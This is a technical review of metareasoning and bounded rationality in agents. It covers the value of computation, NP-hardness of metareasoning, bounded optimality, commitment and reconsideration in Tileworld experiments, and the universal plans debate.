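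Horvitz and Breese stop the regress by adding a constant to the total time to account for calculating t*, 0.01 seconds in their example. This works because their formula is short and the agent already knows k and c. In the general case, optimising the choice of computations takes much more computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that in many settings with a good reasoner, perfect metareasoning is likely to do worse than none, because the agent computes more to reach the same answer. Some metareasoning can still be better than either extreme.

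Conitzer and Sandholm proved that three basic metareasoning problems are NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem without the computing time growing explosively with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

- **Dividing time between problems.** A newspaper company has until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours of computing, it can save 2.5 by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all its time on the third city. One extra hour changes the whole schedule. The general problem is NP-complete (NP-hard, but with solutions that are easy to check), even if the company knows exactly how much each hour will save.
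- **Choosing which actions to evaluate.** The digging robot faces this problem when its time for tests is limited. It is NP-hard even if each action needs at most one test and can only turn out to be worth −1, 0 or 1.
- **Choosing tests to identify the situation.** The robot at the gap faces this problem. It is NP-hard even if each situation allows only one answer to each test. In general it is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe to be harder still.

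The first problem becomes easy if every algorithm has steadily diminishing returns. Returns tend to diminish, but many algorithms make no improvement during a set-up phase, or improve again after switching methods. The results also concern how difficulty grows in the worst case, so a robot with three sites can still compare all its options. Conitzer and Sandholm say they are not arguing against metareasoning, and suggest looking for fast approximations and easier special cases.

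### Planning while the state drifts

Lin analyses metareasoning for agents that, like the drone described earlier, may stay in place or drift while they think. At each step, the agent either takes the action its current policy recommends or thinks for one step, an action called NOP. The value of computation is the expected cost of acting now minus the expected cost of thinking first. Both include all the costs incurred on the way to the goal, so the agent needs no separate penalty for time, and the ranking of its actions can change.

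Lin proves that this metareasoning problem is at most polynomially harder than the original planning problem. If the planner needs N steps for the original problem, the time needed for the metareasoning problem grows no faster than some fixed power of N. In the proof, Lin pairs each world state with each stage of the planner's computation and makes each pair one state in a larger problem. With 10,000 world states and a planner that takes a million steps, the larger problem has ten billion states.

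The theorem covers the time needed to solve the metareasoning problem as a mathematical exercise. It doesn't show that an agent could solve the problem while acting, and Lin gives three reasons why optimal metareasoning is impractical.

- It costs more than solving the original problem, so the agent has to decide how much time to give it, and the regress begins.
- The proof builds the larger problem by running the planner to the end. By then the agent has already solved the original problem and has no need to decide whether to continue.
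- The proof assumes that the agent knows in advance how each step of thinking will change its policy. Without this knowledge, the agent would have to learn it, which is harder still.

Lin therefore uses an approximation in which the agent assumes it will think for at most one more step and then never again. The planner keeps an upper limit on the cost of each action and lowers it as it computes. The agent assumes that the next step will lower each limit by no more than the previous step did, and uses this to estimate whether its choice of action might change. It repeats the estimate at every step, so it can still think for more than one step.

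The tests used a windy grid of 10,000 cells. In one version, the agent stayed in place while it thought, and its initial policy was about ten times worse than the best possible one. In that version, the approximation beat every simple rule Lin compared it with, including rules tuned for that grid.

In another version, the wind moved the agent while it thought, and almost everywhere blew it away from the goal. Thinking very little worked best. A rule that thought for one to three steps and then acted was close to optimal, while the approximation gained little over the initial policy. The approximation did well in many runs, but in others the agent thought too long and drifted into a cell it had never seen. It had no record of how thinking changed its estimates in that cell, so it had to think again and drifted further. When Lin added winds that helped the agent recover, the approximation did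 much better. The approximation was therefore least reliable where delay was hardest to undo and the agent most needed to know when to stop thinking.

### Judging programs instead of decisions

Russell and Subramanian propose avoiding the regress by judging whole programs instead of single decisions. They compare four standards of rationality.

- A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every instant. No real agent can do this in a complicated environment, because choosing takes time.
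- A calculatively rational agent eventually finds what would have been the best action when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.
- A metalevel rational agent finds the best combination of computation and action for each decision, which leads to the regress.
- A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program for its machine and environment.

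Formally, the bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over all programs l that the machine M can run.

V is the expected utility of everything that happens when machine M runs program l in the set of environments E. This includes what happens while the program is computing, so V accounts for the time spent on thinking and on metareasoning, which is reasoning about its own reasoning. A program that spends too long on either gets a lower score, and a program that does no metareasoning may get the highest. Some program must score best, because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs.

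### The mail-sorting machine

Russell and Subramanian show how to find a bounded-optimal program for a simulated mail sorter. The machine reads each letter's postal code and sends the letter to a bin. Letters arrive at random intervals, and the machine must sort each one before the next arrives. It can choose from 40 neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. A signal announces the next letter, so the machine can always use the best answer it has by then.

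The best program depends on what the designer knows about the deadline. If the deadline is fixed, the machine should run the most accurate network that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second of delay lowers the value of the result by the same amount, it should run the network with the highest accuracy after subtracting the loss from its running time. In both cases one network is enough. If the deadline is random, it may be better to run several in order, from fast and rough to slow and accurate.

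Suppose, as an invented example, that the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within ten seconds. One network takes one second and is right 40% of the time, and another takes five seconds and is right 80% of the time. The fast network alone sorts 36% of letters correctly and the slow one 40%, because the next letter sometimes arrives before a network has finished. Running the fast network and then the slow one sorts 52% correctly.

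In the simulation, Russell and Subramanian's method searched for the best sequence of networks before the machine started work. Performance was highest at around six letters a minute, where the best sequence gained about 7% more utility per second than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence's advantage grew as letters arrived less regularly. The machine does no metareasoning while it sorts, because it runs the networks in a fixed order and stops at the signal. Even so, no other program built from the same networks does better on average.

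Russell and Subramanian describe a universal program for cases where the designer does not know how deadlines are distributed. It runs a series of programs, each designed for twice as much time as the one before. Whenever the deadline comes, the last completed program has had at least about a quarter of the elapsed time. On a machine four times as fast, the universal program therefore does at least as well as a program designed for the actual deadlines. It still needs a signal that time is up or, if the value of a result falls steadily with delay, a target quality at which to stop.

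### Who finds the program?

Bounded optimality leaves the hard computation, the search for the best program, to design time. This is often worthwhile because the agent can use the result for many decisions. But V doesn't include the computation spent on the search, and the search may be infeasible. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^67,108,864 programs. Russell and Subramanian say that at least one of these must play the best tournament chess, but they don't say which one.

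Their proofs cover only simple agents that choose from a given set of procedures and face separate episodes drawn from the same distribution. They expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for larger classes of programs. One looser standard they propose accepts a program if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would match any other program running on the original machine.

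An agent's best program may also change as the agent learns. If the program is too small to hold everything the agent needs, they suggest, the agent may have to work to a shorter horizon and rewrite the program as it becomes obsolete. A program can therefore go out of date as a decision can, though usually more slowly.

### A stopping rule for agents that use tools

Language-model agents often query databases or other tools before they act, and many stop only when they reach a fixed limit on steps or tokens. Di Gioia (March 2026), in *Cognitive Friction*, instead proposes a rule based on the value of computation. With the paper's cost weights combined into two, the value of a query a is

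U(a) = ΔH(a) − w₁[C + Ω(a)] − w₂[t + τ(a)].

ΔH(a) is how much the agent expects the query to reduce its uncertainty. C is the congestion that the agent's earlier queries have caused, and Ω(a) is the load this query would add. The time elapsed is t, and the query would take τ(a). The agent makes the query with the highest value and stops when none is positive. Unlike Russell and Wefald's rule, this one rewards any reduction in uncertainty, even one that could not change the decision.

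Di Gioia tested the rule in a simulated emergency, where an agent had to identify one of five diseases while the patient's chance of survival fell. A blood test took 5 units of time and a scan took 45. An agent that chose the most informative test regardless of time started with the scan. It took 114.5 units on average and left the patient with a viability score of 56.8 out of 100. An agent using the new rule started with the blood test, took 14.5 units and left the patient with a score of 93.0. Both agents always found the right disease, because Di Gioia designed the task so that enough queries would identify it.

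Most of the improvement came from choosing faster tests. When the first agent kept its preference for scans but stopped at about the same level of uncertainty as the new rule, its score rose only to 60.2. With exactly three scans, its score fell to 50.9. A second simulation, about network security, gave similar results. In both main tests, the agent chose between one quick query and one slow one, and the agent it was compared with ignored time. The results are therefore stronger evidence that accounting for delay helps than that this particular formula is a good way to do it.

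Di Gioia also tried the rule on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 60 questions about invented countries and people. The agent could answer from memory, retrieve documents first, or decline to answer. It measured its uncertainty by sampling five answers and checking how much they varied. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each retrieval subtracted 1. The agent using the rule averaged 2.20 points per question, while one that always retrieved documents averaged 5.33. Di Gioia presents this as a check that the rule can run on a real model, not as a performance test. On five questions, all five samples agreed, so the agent retrieved nothing, and its answers to all five questions were wrong.

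To estimate the value of retrieval, the agent retrieved the documents and sampled five new answers using them. It decided whether retrieval was worthwhile only after doing this, and its score included no penalty for the trial. In a world that kept changing, the agent would have lost that time whichever way it decided.

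## When should an agent keep to a plan it has already made?

An agent that keeps to its plan can act at once because it has already done some of the thinking, but it may carry on after the reasons for the plan no longer hold. If it instead thinks again before every step, it repeats much of the same deliberation. Bratman and colleagues argued that an agent should normally keep to its plans, because a plan saves no thinking if the agent keeps reconsidering it.

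### How plans limit deliberation

In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, an agent stores its beliefs about the world, its desires, and its intentions, which are the things it has committed itself to doing. Suppose the agent intends to be at a meeting this afternoon. It no longer has to weigh every way of spending the afternoon, only how to get to the meeting. It can ignore options that would make it miss the meeting and make its other plans on the assumption that it will be there.

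The agent can also leave parts of a plan open. If it decides to buy a book, it can choose the route and the method of payment later. Detailed plans for the far future are often wasted because the world may change in ways the agent cannot foresee.

A new option then goes through the following steps.

1. The agent thinks of the option, either as a way to do something it already intends or because something in the world has changed.
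2. A compatibility filter compares the option with the agent's existing plans. If they are compatible, the agent deliberates about the option.
3. In parallel, a filter override checks whether the option meets any of the conditions for reopening a plan.
4. If the option is incompatible and meets none of these conditions, the agent ignores it. If it meets one, the agent weighs the option against what it had planned, and may still keep the plan.

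The filter saves time only if it takes much less computation than deliberation. One such filter would compare only the times and places of actions. Bratman and his co-authors accept that such a filter may be "leaky" and let through some incompatible options, or "clogged" and block some compatible ones.

### When caution pays

They call an agent cautious when it reconsiders a plan because of an incompatible option, and bold when it keeps to the plan anyway. Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie goes to fix a faulty display, intending to replace the picture tube, and brings a new one. The table shows six things that could happen when Rosie arrives.

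| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Does this pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned down | Reconsiders, and turns it up instead | Yes, it saves an expensive tube |
| The old tube can be repaired, which is slightly better than replacing it | Reconsiders, and repairs it | No, deciding takes more time than the repair is worth |
| The old tube can be repaired but will probably fail again soon | Reconsiders, and replaces it as planned | No, the deliberation changes nothing |
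| There is a spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | Carries on | Yes |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing the two would be quick | Carries on | No |
| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing the two would hold up important work | Carries on | Yes |

In the last case, Rosie uses the worse tube and is still right not to think about the choice. Whether thinking is worthwhile depends on the value of the better choice minus the value of whatever else Rosie could have done in the time.

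The designer can make the override more or less sensitive, but no setting avoids every mistake. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever there is an alternative to replacing one, even though this will sometimes waste time. A less sensitive override would waste less time but miss some savings. Bratman and colleagues add that an agent that deliberated only when this would lead to a worthwhile change would not need to deliberate, because it could adopt any option that prompted it to.

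### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

How sensitive the override should be depends on the agent's world, so researchers needed a test world whose rate of change they could control. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated grid in which an agent pushes tiles into holes while objects appear and disappear.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version of Tileworld to measure the value of commitment. Holes appear on a grid and later vanish, and the agent scores by reaching them in time. They varied the rate of world change, γ, which is how fast the world runs compared with the agent, and the planning time, p, which is how long the agent takes to make a plan. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the possible score.

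A bold agent finished its plan before making another, while a cautious agent replanned after every step. At p = 4, the bold agent did better. The gap narrowed as planning became quicker, and the cautious agent caught up at high rates of change.

A calculation shows why planning time matters so much. Suppose planning takes as long as p moves, and the agent is d steps from a hole that stays where it is. The bold agent plans once and then walks, so it needs p + d units of time. The cautious agent plans before every step, so it needs d(p + 1). For a hole ten steps away, the times are as follows.

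| Planning time p | Bold agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 50 |
| 1 | 11 | 20 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |

At p = 4, the cautious agent spends four-fifths of its time planning. It always has a fresh plan, but the hole has more than three times as long to vanish before the agent reaches it.

The plain bold agent will walk all the way to a hole that no longer exists. It could avoid the wasted steps by planning again as soon as the hole vanished. This would require almost no extra planning, because the agent would need a plan for another hole anyway.

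Replanning whenever a new hole appears is harder to justify if planning is slow. Most new holes are probably no better than the current target, so the agent would often spend time planning and then keep heading the same way. Suppose one new hole in four is a better target and saves four moves. Replanning for every new hole then saves an average of one move each time, before subtracting planning time. It breaks even if planning takes as long as one move (p = 1) and loses an average of three moves if planning takes as long as four (p = 4).

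*Beliefs, Desires and Intentions* (Payne, 2017), a set of university lecture slides, names two of these attitudes. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it. A single-minded agent also drops an intention that has become impossible. An agent that abandons its plan only when its target vanishes is single-minded.

### Do fast worlds call for more deliberation?

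Later writers often draw a simpler lesson from the experiment. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011) reports that bold agents do better in more static domains and cautious ones in highly dynamic domains. *Robots with the Best of Intentions* (Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, 1999) similarly claims that an agent in a rapidly changing environment should deliberate a lot, so that it does not pursue goals that have become impossible. This lesson seems to contradict both the bold agent's success at p = 4 and the argument that a fast-changing world leaves no time to think.

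Much of the disagreement comes from ignoring the time replanning takes. Parsons and colleagues call an agent optimal if it deliberates whenever doing so will change its intentions and never otherwise. By that standard, Rosie was right to reconsider when the old tube turned out to be repairable, even though the deliberation took more time than it was worth. If deliberation took no time, an agent in a faster-changing world should deliberate more, because its intentions go out of date more often.

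A rough model shows how speed and cost combine. It is an illustration only, and assumes an agent that cannot tell whether its plan is still good without making a new one. Suppose the agent replans after every m moves, planning takes as long as p moves, and a change that spoils the plan arrives with a small probability λ at each move. Planning adds p/m to the time per move. The chance that a change spoils the plan before the next replanning is about λm, and the agent then wastes about half the interval, or m/2 moves. The loss per move is therefore about

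p/m + λm/2,

which is smallest when

m* = √(2p/λ).

With p = 4 and λ = 0.005, the agent should replan every 40 moves. If the world changes four times as fast, it should replan every 20 moves, and if planning also becomes four times as quick, every 10. The agent should therefore replan more often when the world changes faster and less often when planning takes longer. Even at the best interval, the loss is √(2pλ) per move, so it doubles when the world changes four times as fast. The model leaves out changes that arrive during planning, which increase the loss for slow planners.

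Easily detected warning signs can be a better guide to when to replan than any fixed interval. A single-minded agent that can effortlessly see that its target has gone can replan only when necessary. The agents in *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* similarly record which facts each piece of reasoning depends on and use this record to determine when to reconsider. In a fast-changing simulation of air combat, they did better than less cautious agents. This supports watching closely for relevant changes, which doesn't require replanning at every step.

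Parsons and colleagues designed a robot controller that separates checking a plan, which takes little computation, from choosing one, which takes more. In their simulated example, a robot called Milou must take potato crisps from rooms A and B of a food factory to a laboratory. A navigation program steers the robot and, ten times a second, rates the adequacy of its current route from 0 to 1. A separate program decides which room to visit, and reconsiders when the rating falls.

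Milou sets out for room A and finds the main door closed, so the rating drops to 0. The navigation program finds another route through a cluttered corridor, rated only 0.2. The second program then reconsiders the plan and sends the robot to room B first. When Milou returns, the door to A is still closed and the rating falls again. There is no other room left to visit, so deliberating doesn't change the plan, and the robot takes the corridor.

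The controller avoids some unnecessary deliberation by waiting briefly after a problem arises, which gives the navigation program a chance to solve it. However, the rating covers only the current route, so the controller would miss opportunities such as a shortcut through an open door.

### A larger test of commitment

Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, repeated Kinny and Georgeff's test in a Tileworld that gave the agent more to think about. Holes and tiles had shapes, and the agent earned more for filling a hole with matching tiles. It could carry several tiles at once, but this used fuel faster, and it had to refuel at a filling station. It could also score by stockpiling tiles in particular places.

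The experiment compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change. The least committed agent stopped to weigh every change it noticed, while the most committed one seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan. Each combination had 51 trials, for a total of 7,854. Each trial lasted 80,000 clock ticks, where a tick is the time the agent takes to move one unit of distance.

More committed agents tended to score higher. On a scale of 1 to 60 for the rate of change, the most committed agent had a statistically significant advantage over the least committed one at every rate from 3 to 50. Beyond a certain point, though, further increases in commitment no longer helped and further decreases no longer hurt.

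The advantage was small in slow worlds, grew as the world sped up, peaked and then shrank. Pollack attributes this to two effects that both grow with the rate of change. In a slow world, few new options come up and the agent usually has time to consider them, so ignoring them saves little. In a faster world, the agent meets more options and has less time for each, so filtering them out saves more. But the agent also completes fewer of its tasks, so each good opportunity it ignores is a greater loss.

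At the highest rate of change, both agents scored so badly that the test could hardly have shown a difference. At the lowest, scores varied widely because some worlds happened to let the agent complete every task. The lack of a significant advantage at either rate is therefore weak evidence that commitment stops mattering there. The most committed agent had the higher average score at every rate tested, which counts against the rule that agents should be more cautious in fast-changing worlds. But its advantage was modest, so other parts of an agent's design could easily matter more.

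### Letting the agent decide when to reconsider

The designers fixed each agent's level of commitment, though Bratman and colleagues had suggested in a footnote that an agent might adjust its own override. The override would become harder to trigger after too much fruitless deliberation and easier to trigger after too many missed opportunities.

Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, built an agent that decides at each step whether to reconsider. They adapted the value of computation, treating deliberation as one more action that the agent can choose. In their version of Tileworld, the agent heads for the nearest hole and keeps going as long as

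d < D/n.

Here d is the distance to the target, D is the average distance from the agent to every square on the grid, and n is the agent's estimate of how many holes have appeared since it last deliberated. The agent bases this estimate on how fast the world changes, without knowing where or when the holes appeared. If D is 9 and n is 3, the threshold is 3, so an agent two steps from its target carries on and an agent five steps away reconsiders. The closer an agent is to its target, the less likely it is that a new hole is even closer.

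The comparison takes very little computation. Payne notes that this kind of control depends on deciding whether to reconsider being much cheaper than deliberating.

They tested this adaptive agent against a bold and a cautious one on a grid 20 squares wide, with 25 trials of 15,000 steps. Dynamism, the speed of the world's clock relative to the agent's, ranged from 1 to 80. When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one in slow worlds, but the cautious one moved ahead at a dynamism of about 28. At that speed, a typical hole lasted for about 21 of the agent's steps, and a new one appeared about every five steps.

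Oddly, the cautious agent sometimes did worse even when planning took no time. One possible reason is that it always headed for the nearest hole, so a new hole could draw it away from one it was already approaching.

The adaptive agent beat the bold and cautious agents at every speed when planning took no time. With a planning time of four steps, the cautious agent's performance fell most, and the adaptive agent did about as well as the bold one. Schut and Wooldridge still judge the adaptive agent better because it made far fewer moves. Whether that matters depends on the task, since moves didn't reduce the score in their Tileworld but would have used up fuel in Pollack's.

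The adaptive agent also became less committed to its plans as planning became slower. The paper's explanation is that more can happen in the world while the agent plans, so it should replan sooner. The square-root model suggests the opposite, since a plan that takes longer to make is worth keeping for longer. The agent's Tileworld rule has no term for planning time, although the general theory behind it does. The agent therefore had no direct way to account for the time a new plan would take, which may be why its advantage disappeared when planning was slow.

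The agent also had to be told how often holes appear and disappear, and these rates never changed. If the world had sped up, the agent would have kept using the wrong estimate of n until someone corrected it. The philosopher Cariani argued in 2024 that the theory of when artificial agents should reconsider their intentions still urgently needs work.

### What Tileworld leaves out

Kinny and Georgeff's agent had perfect knowledge of the current state of the grid without any effort, which made it easy to replan at exactly the right moment. A robot whose camera cannot see the target would have to go and look, or guess whether the target was still there. A false alarm would also make it abandon a good plan.

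The agent also planned for only one hole at a time. Such plans are short, so the agent loses little by dropping one and will soon have to make another anyway. A delivery driver with twenty stops would lose more by dropping the whole plan, because one cancelled order may affect only a small part of the route and the work of planning the rest would be wasted.

The experimenters chose the planning time. In practice, planning time depends on the problem, the method and the hardware, and the agent may not know in advance how long a new plan will take. The agent may also be able to repair a plan faster than make a new one, as Fritz and McIlraith's planner does. Faster repair lowers the effective value of p, which makes frequent reconsideration more attractive.

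A bold Tileworld agent that follows an outdated plan wastes some moves and perhaps misses a hole, but in Snake, following an outdated plan can end the game. An agent that can make irreversible mistakes has reason to check its plan before dangerous steps, even when a new hole or a better route would not justify reconsidering the plan.

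## Can every response be worked out in advance?

An agent that already had a response for every situation would never have to choose between following an outdated plan and stopping to make a new one. It would observe the situation, look up the action and take it. All the deliberation would happen before the agent had to act, so the world could not change partway through. In the late 1980s, researchers disagreed about whether anyone could build such an agent for a world of realistic size.

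### Universal plans

*Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) described a planner that produces these responses automatically. The planner takes only a goal as input, whereas classical planners also need a start state. Because the robot's starting point and what will happen to it are unknown, the planner works out a reaction for each anticipated class of situations. Its output, called a universal plan, is therefore a policy despite the name.

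Schoppers used a world of toy blocks in which a wandering baby sometimes knocks the blocks over. A simplified universal plan for putting block A on block B might look like this:

1. If A is on B, stop.
2. Otherwise, if there is something on top of A or B, move it to the table.
3. Otherwise, put A on B.

If the baby knocks A off, the robot doesn't need a new plan, because it is back at the second or third rule and carries on from there. If the baby happens to put A on B, the robot stops.

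The planner derives its rules from a description of what each action does. In his doctoral thesis, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans*, Schoppers (1989) explains that the robot could usually find something to do just by searching this description while acting, but the reaction might come too late or be seriously wrong. The planner does the searching beforehand and adds rules that steer the robot away from mistakes.

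### Pengi and other reactive systems

Other researchers were also trying to make agents respond faster. In *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, Kaelbling (1987) argued that a system in an unpredictable environment must respond to changes as they happen, and that a robot cannot do this if it follows a plan without checking the results.

In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) went further and questioned whether everyday activity depends on plans at all. Their program, also called Pengi, plays the video game Pengo. As Spector describes the game in *Situated Activity*, the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it, and both the penguin and the bees can kick the blocks to make them slide. Pengi has no explicit model of this world and decides what to do from moment to moment.

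Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, rejected critics' description of Pengi as an approximate universal plan, and even the label "reactive". Pengi's visual system keeps track of points of interest, so the program may respond differently to the same sensor readings at different times. A universal plan has no such memory, so it always responds to the same readings in the same way.

### The counting argument

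Ginsberg argued in *Universal Planning* (1989) that universal plans would usually be too large to store. He defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to actions that the agent can take immediately. This rules out "think about what to do" as an action, since an agent whose plan was to do that in every situation would just be an ordinary planner.

The argument is easiest to follow for an agent with two possible actions, such as "go" and "wait".

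1. The agent has n sensors, each of which reads yes or no. If every combination of readings can occur, there are 2^n situations.
2. A policy chooses one of two actions in each situation, so there are 2^(2^n) policies. With two sensors, there are four situations and 16 policies.
3. A description of at most s bits is a string of zeros and ones. There are fewer than 2^(s+1) such strings, so they can describe fewer than 2^(s+1) policies.
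4. If s is 2^n − 11, that is enough for fewer than one policy in a thousand.
5. Most policies therefore need about 2^n bits, or one bit for every situation.

No clever notation can do much better than a plain table for most policies, and each new sensor doubles the size of the table.

| Sensors | Situations | Storage for a typical two-action policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 bits |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 bits (128 bytes) |
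| 30 | About 1.1 billion | About 134 megabytes |
| 50 | About 1.1 quadrillion | About 141 terabytes |

Ginsberg counted circuits instead of bits. His circuits are built from gates that each combine two yes-or-no inputs into one output. With *n* sensors and *a* output wires for actions, there are at most 16^*g* × (*g* + *n*)^(2*g*+*a*) circuits of *g* gates. He concluded that a typical universal plan needs on the order of 2^*n* gates. The exact figure is somewhat lower, because each gate in so large a circuit takes roughly 2*n* bits to describe, but a typical policy for 50 sensors still needs more than ten trillion gates. Making the actions less precise doesn't help much, since the same count applies to a circuit that decides only whether to act.

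### Useful policies are not typical

Chapman replied that the count applies to any function of many inputs, not just to planning, so it would equally show that vision is impossible, because an image has many pixels. Vision is possible because the patterns in images are far from arbitrary. A typical policy in Ginsberg's count is like one made by tossing a coin for each situation, and nobody wants a robot to follow such a policy.

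Suppose an agent has 50 sensors but only ten of them affect which action is best. Its policy then needs only 1,024 bits instead of 141 terabytes, plus about 34 bits to specify which ten sensors matter. The policy still covers the same number of situations, with about a trillion of them sharing each entry.

Ginsberg noticed that his argument might count against planners too, since a computer running one is also a collection of gates. He answered that people can work out what to do, so programs presumably can too, as long as the environment is reasonably predictable. This weakens his case considerably, because a planner, together with its description of actions and its goal, determines what the agent will do in every situation. It is therefore itself a description of a policy. If a policy has no short description, no small planner can produce it, however long it runs. So the counting argument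 alone gives no reason to prefer planning to looking up the answer.

A better reason for an agent to deliberate is that some policies have short descriptions but take a long time to apply. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but nobody knows a quick way to find it. Ginsberg pointed out that shifting a single piece by one square may completely change the best move. When it does, positions that look alike need different responses, and a table that groups them together will be wrong for some of them.

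### The fruitcake problem

Ginsberg's test case was nine blocks that a robot must stack to spell "fruitcake". There are more than 362,880 possible situations. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson had written a universal plan for this problem, but he gave his robot sensors that reported how much of the word was complete and which block had to move first. Ginsberg objected that these sensors supplied most of the answer. The objection matters for speed as well as storage, because a sensor that takes a second to work out which block to move delays the robot as much as a planner that takes a second.

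Chapman responded with Blockhead, a program that copies a stack of lettered blocks. The program's general visual system can move a few markers around the scene and report what is under them. A circuit of 152 gates controls the markers and the robot's moves.

1. Find the bottom block of the stack to be copied.
2. Find a block with the same letter for the new stack.
3. If other blocks are on top of it, move them to the table one at a time.
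4. Put the block on the new stack.
5. Move up one block in the original stack and repeat from step 2. Stop when there are no more blocks.

Chapman showed Blockhead, a small circuit, solving a problem with 45 blocks, which have about 10^56 possible arrangements, and reported that it acts correctly in all of them. The circuit can be so small because it ignores most differences between arrangements. For example, it clears away whatever is on top of the block it needs without first identifying what it is removing.

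The 152 gates don't include the visual system, which finds a block with a given letter. Most of the visual system's operations would be useful for many other tasks, so it is a fairer aid than Nilsson's sensors. But as implemented, it read the blocks' positions directly from the simulator instead of from an image. Blockhead also looks at the scene several times between moves and uses markers to remember places. If the baby moved a block in the meantime, a marker could be in the wrong place. Blockhead therefore still does some computation while acting and can act on stale information, though it doesn't search through possible futures.

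Rules with variables can produce similar savings. A rule such as "if something is on block x, remove it" applies to every block. Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, estimated that a plan without variables for w possible states would grow on average in proportion to w/log w. A world with N blocks has about N^N states, but his universal plans, which use variables, grew only as N³. With nine blocks, N^N is about 387 million and N³ is 729.

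He also derived a general estimate, in which variables reduce the size from w/log w to about

(w/log w)^(1/log_p(p + (b − 1)v)).

Here p is the number of conditions an action requires, v is the number of those conditions that introduce a new variable, and b is the number of objects each variable could stand for. If v is zero, the exponent is 1 and the plan gets no smaller. With p = 3, v = 1 and b = 9, the exponent is about 0.46, which would reduce a plan of 100 million entries to about 4,600. This reduction depends on the objects being interchangeable, because a single rule could not cover every block if each had its own peculiarities.

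### Reaction plans as caches

An agent could also store responses for only some situations. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) compares universal plans to a cache, where a computer stores answers to avoid recalculating them. A cache uses more space but reduces the average time needed to choose a response. Schoppers considered both extremes of this trade-off undesirable, but thought it was worth using more space than Ginsberg wanted.

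The two sides were closer than the dispute suggests. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from caches that cover only some situations. In his original article, he had said he would not argue against planning for every reasonably likely, or even vaguely likely, contingency. He objected to eliminating online reasoning altogether.

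Defending the cache against the counting argument therefore means accepting that it won't cover everything, which leaves the question of what to do when a situation isn't in the cache. Ginsberg gave the example of a baby who keeps moving the first block while the robot fetches the second. A person might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the choice could depend on whose baby it is. It would be difficult to list all such possibilities beforehand.

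Nilsson proposed that an agent's stored response to an unfamiliar situation should be to call a planner. Ginsberg agreed that this would work but thought it missed the main difficulty. Schoppers had shown that organising stored responses as a decision tree could cut the time needed to find one by about 30%, but Ginsberg expected most of the time to be spent on situations with no stored response.

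In a dynamic environment, the average response time can also be misleading. Suppose a lookup takes 0.01 seconds, planning takes ten seconds, and the cache covers 95% of the situations the agent meets. The average is 0.51 seconds, but one response in twenty takes more than ten seconds. If the uncached situations are emergencies, the delay comes when the agent most needs to act quickly. An agent that always acts at once avoids the delay, but its action will sometimes have nothing to do with its goal. Ginsberg thought this acceptable for a video game, but not for tasks where the agent should be able to do better by thinking harder.

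### Small, fast and complete

In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström thought that neither side had settled the dispute rigorously. They asked whether a universal plan could meet three requirements at once.

- **Small.** Its size, including any working memory, grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the planning problem.
- **Fast.** The time it takes to choose each action is limited in the same way.
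- **Acceptance-complete.** Whenever the goal can be reached, an agent that keeps following the universal plan reaches it after a finite number of actions.

The last requirement is weak. The agent may take a very roundabout route, and if the goal is impossible, it may carry on for ever without noticing. Even so, they proved that universal plans cannot meet all three requirements for every planning problem unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This hierarchy is a series of classes of computational problems, and each level appears to contain harder problems than the one below. If it collapsed, the levels would stop getting harder after a certain point. Most computer scientists believe it doesn't collapse, but nobody has proved this.

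The proof turns a logic puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle has n variables and a list of clauses, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. In the planning version, the agent can set each variable once and can tick off a clause when one of its variables has the right value. The goal is to have every possible clause ticked, and clauses that aren't in the puzzle start off ticked. All puzzles with n variables therefore have the same rules and goal, and differ only in their start state.

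The agent can reach the goal if and only if the puzzle has a solution, and it needs at most 8n³ + 2n actions. A small, fast universal plan would therefore serve as a crib sheet for quickly deciding whether any puzzle of that size has a solution. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton had already proved that such crib sheets would make the hierarchy collapse.

This result avoids the main weakness of the counting argument. It concerns a goal someone might want to achieve, in a world with a short description and simple rules. It also applies to any method of compression, so it holds even with variables like Schoppers's.

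If either size or speed doesn't matter, the other requirements are easy to meet. A huge decision tree can cover every state and give its answer quickly. A small program can find a shortest plan from the current state, take the first action, and plan again. The plan must be a shortest one, because otherwise the agent may never reach its goal. In one of their examples, the agent needs to make p true and can also turn an irrelevant switch on or off. If the switch is on, the planner returns a plan to turn it off and then make p true. If it is off, the plan is to turn it on first. Either plan would work if carried out in full, but an agent that replans after every action will flip the switch forever.

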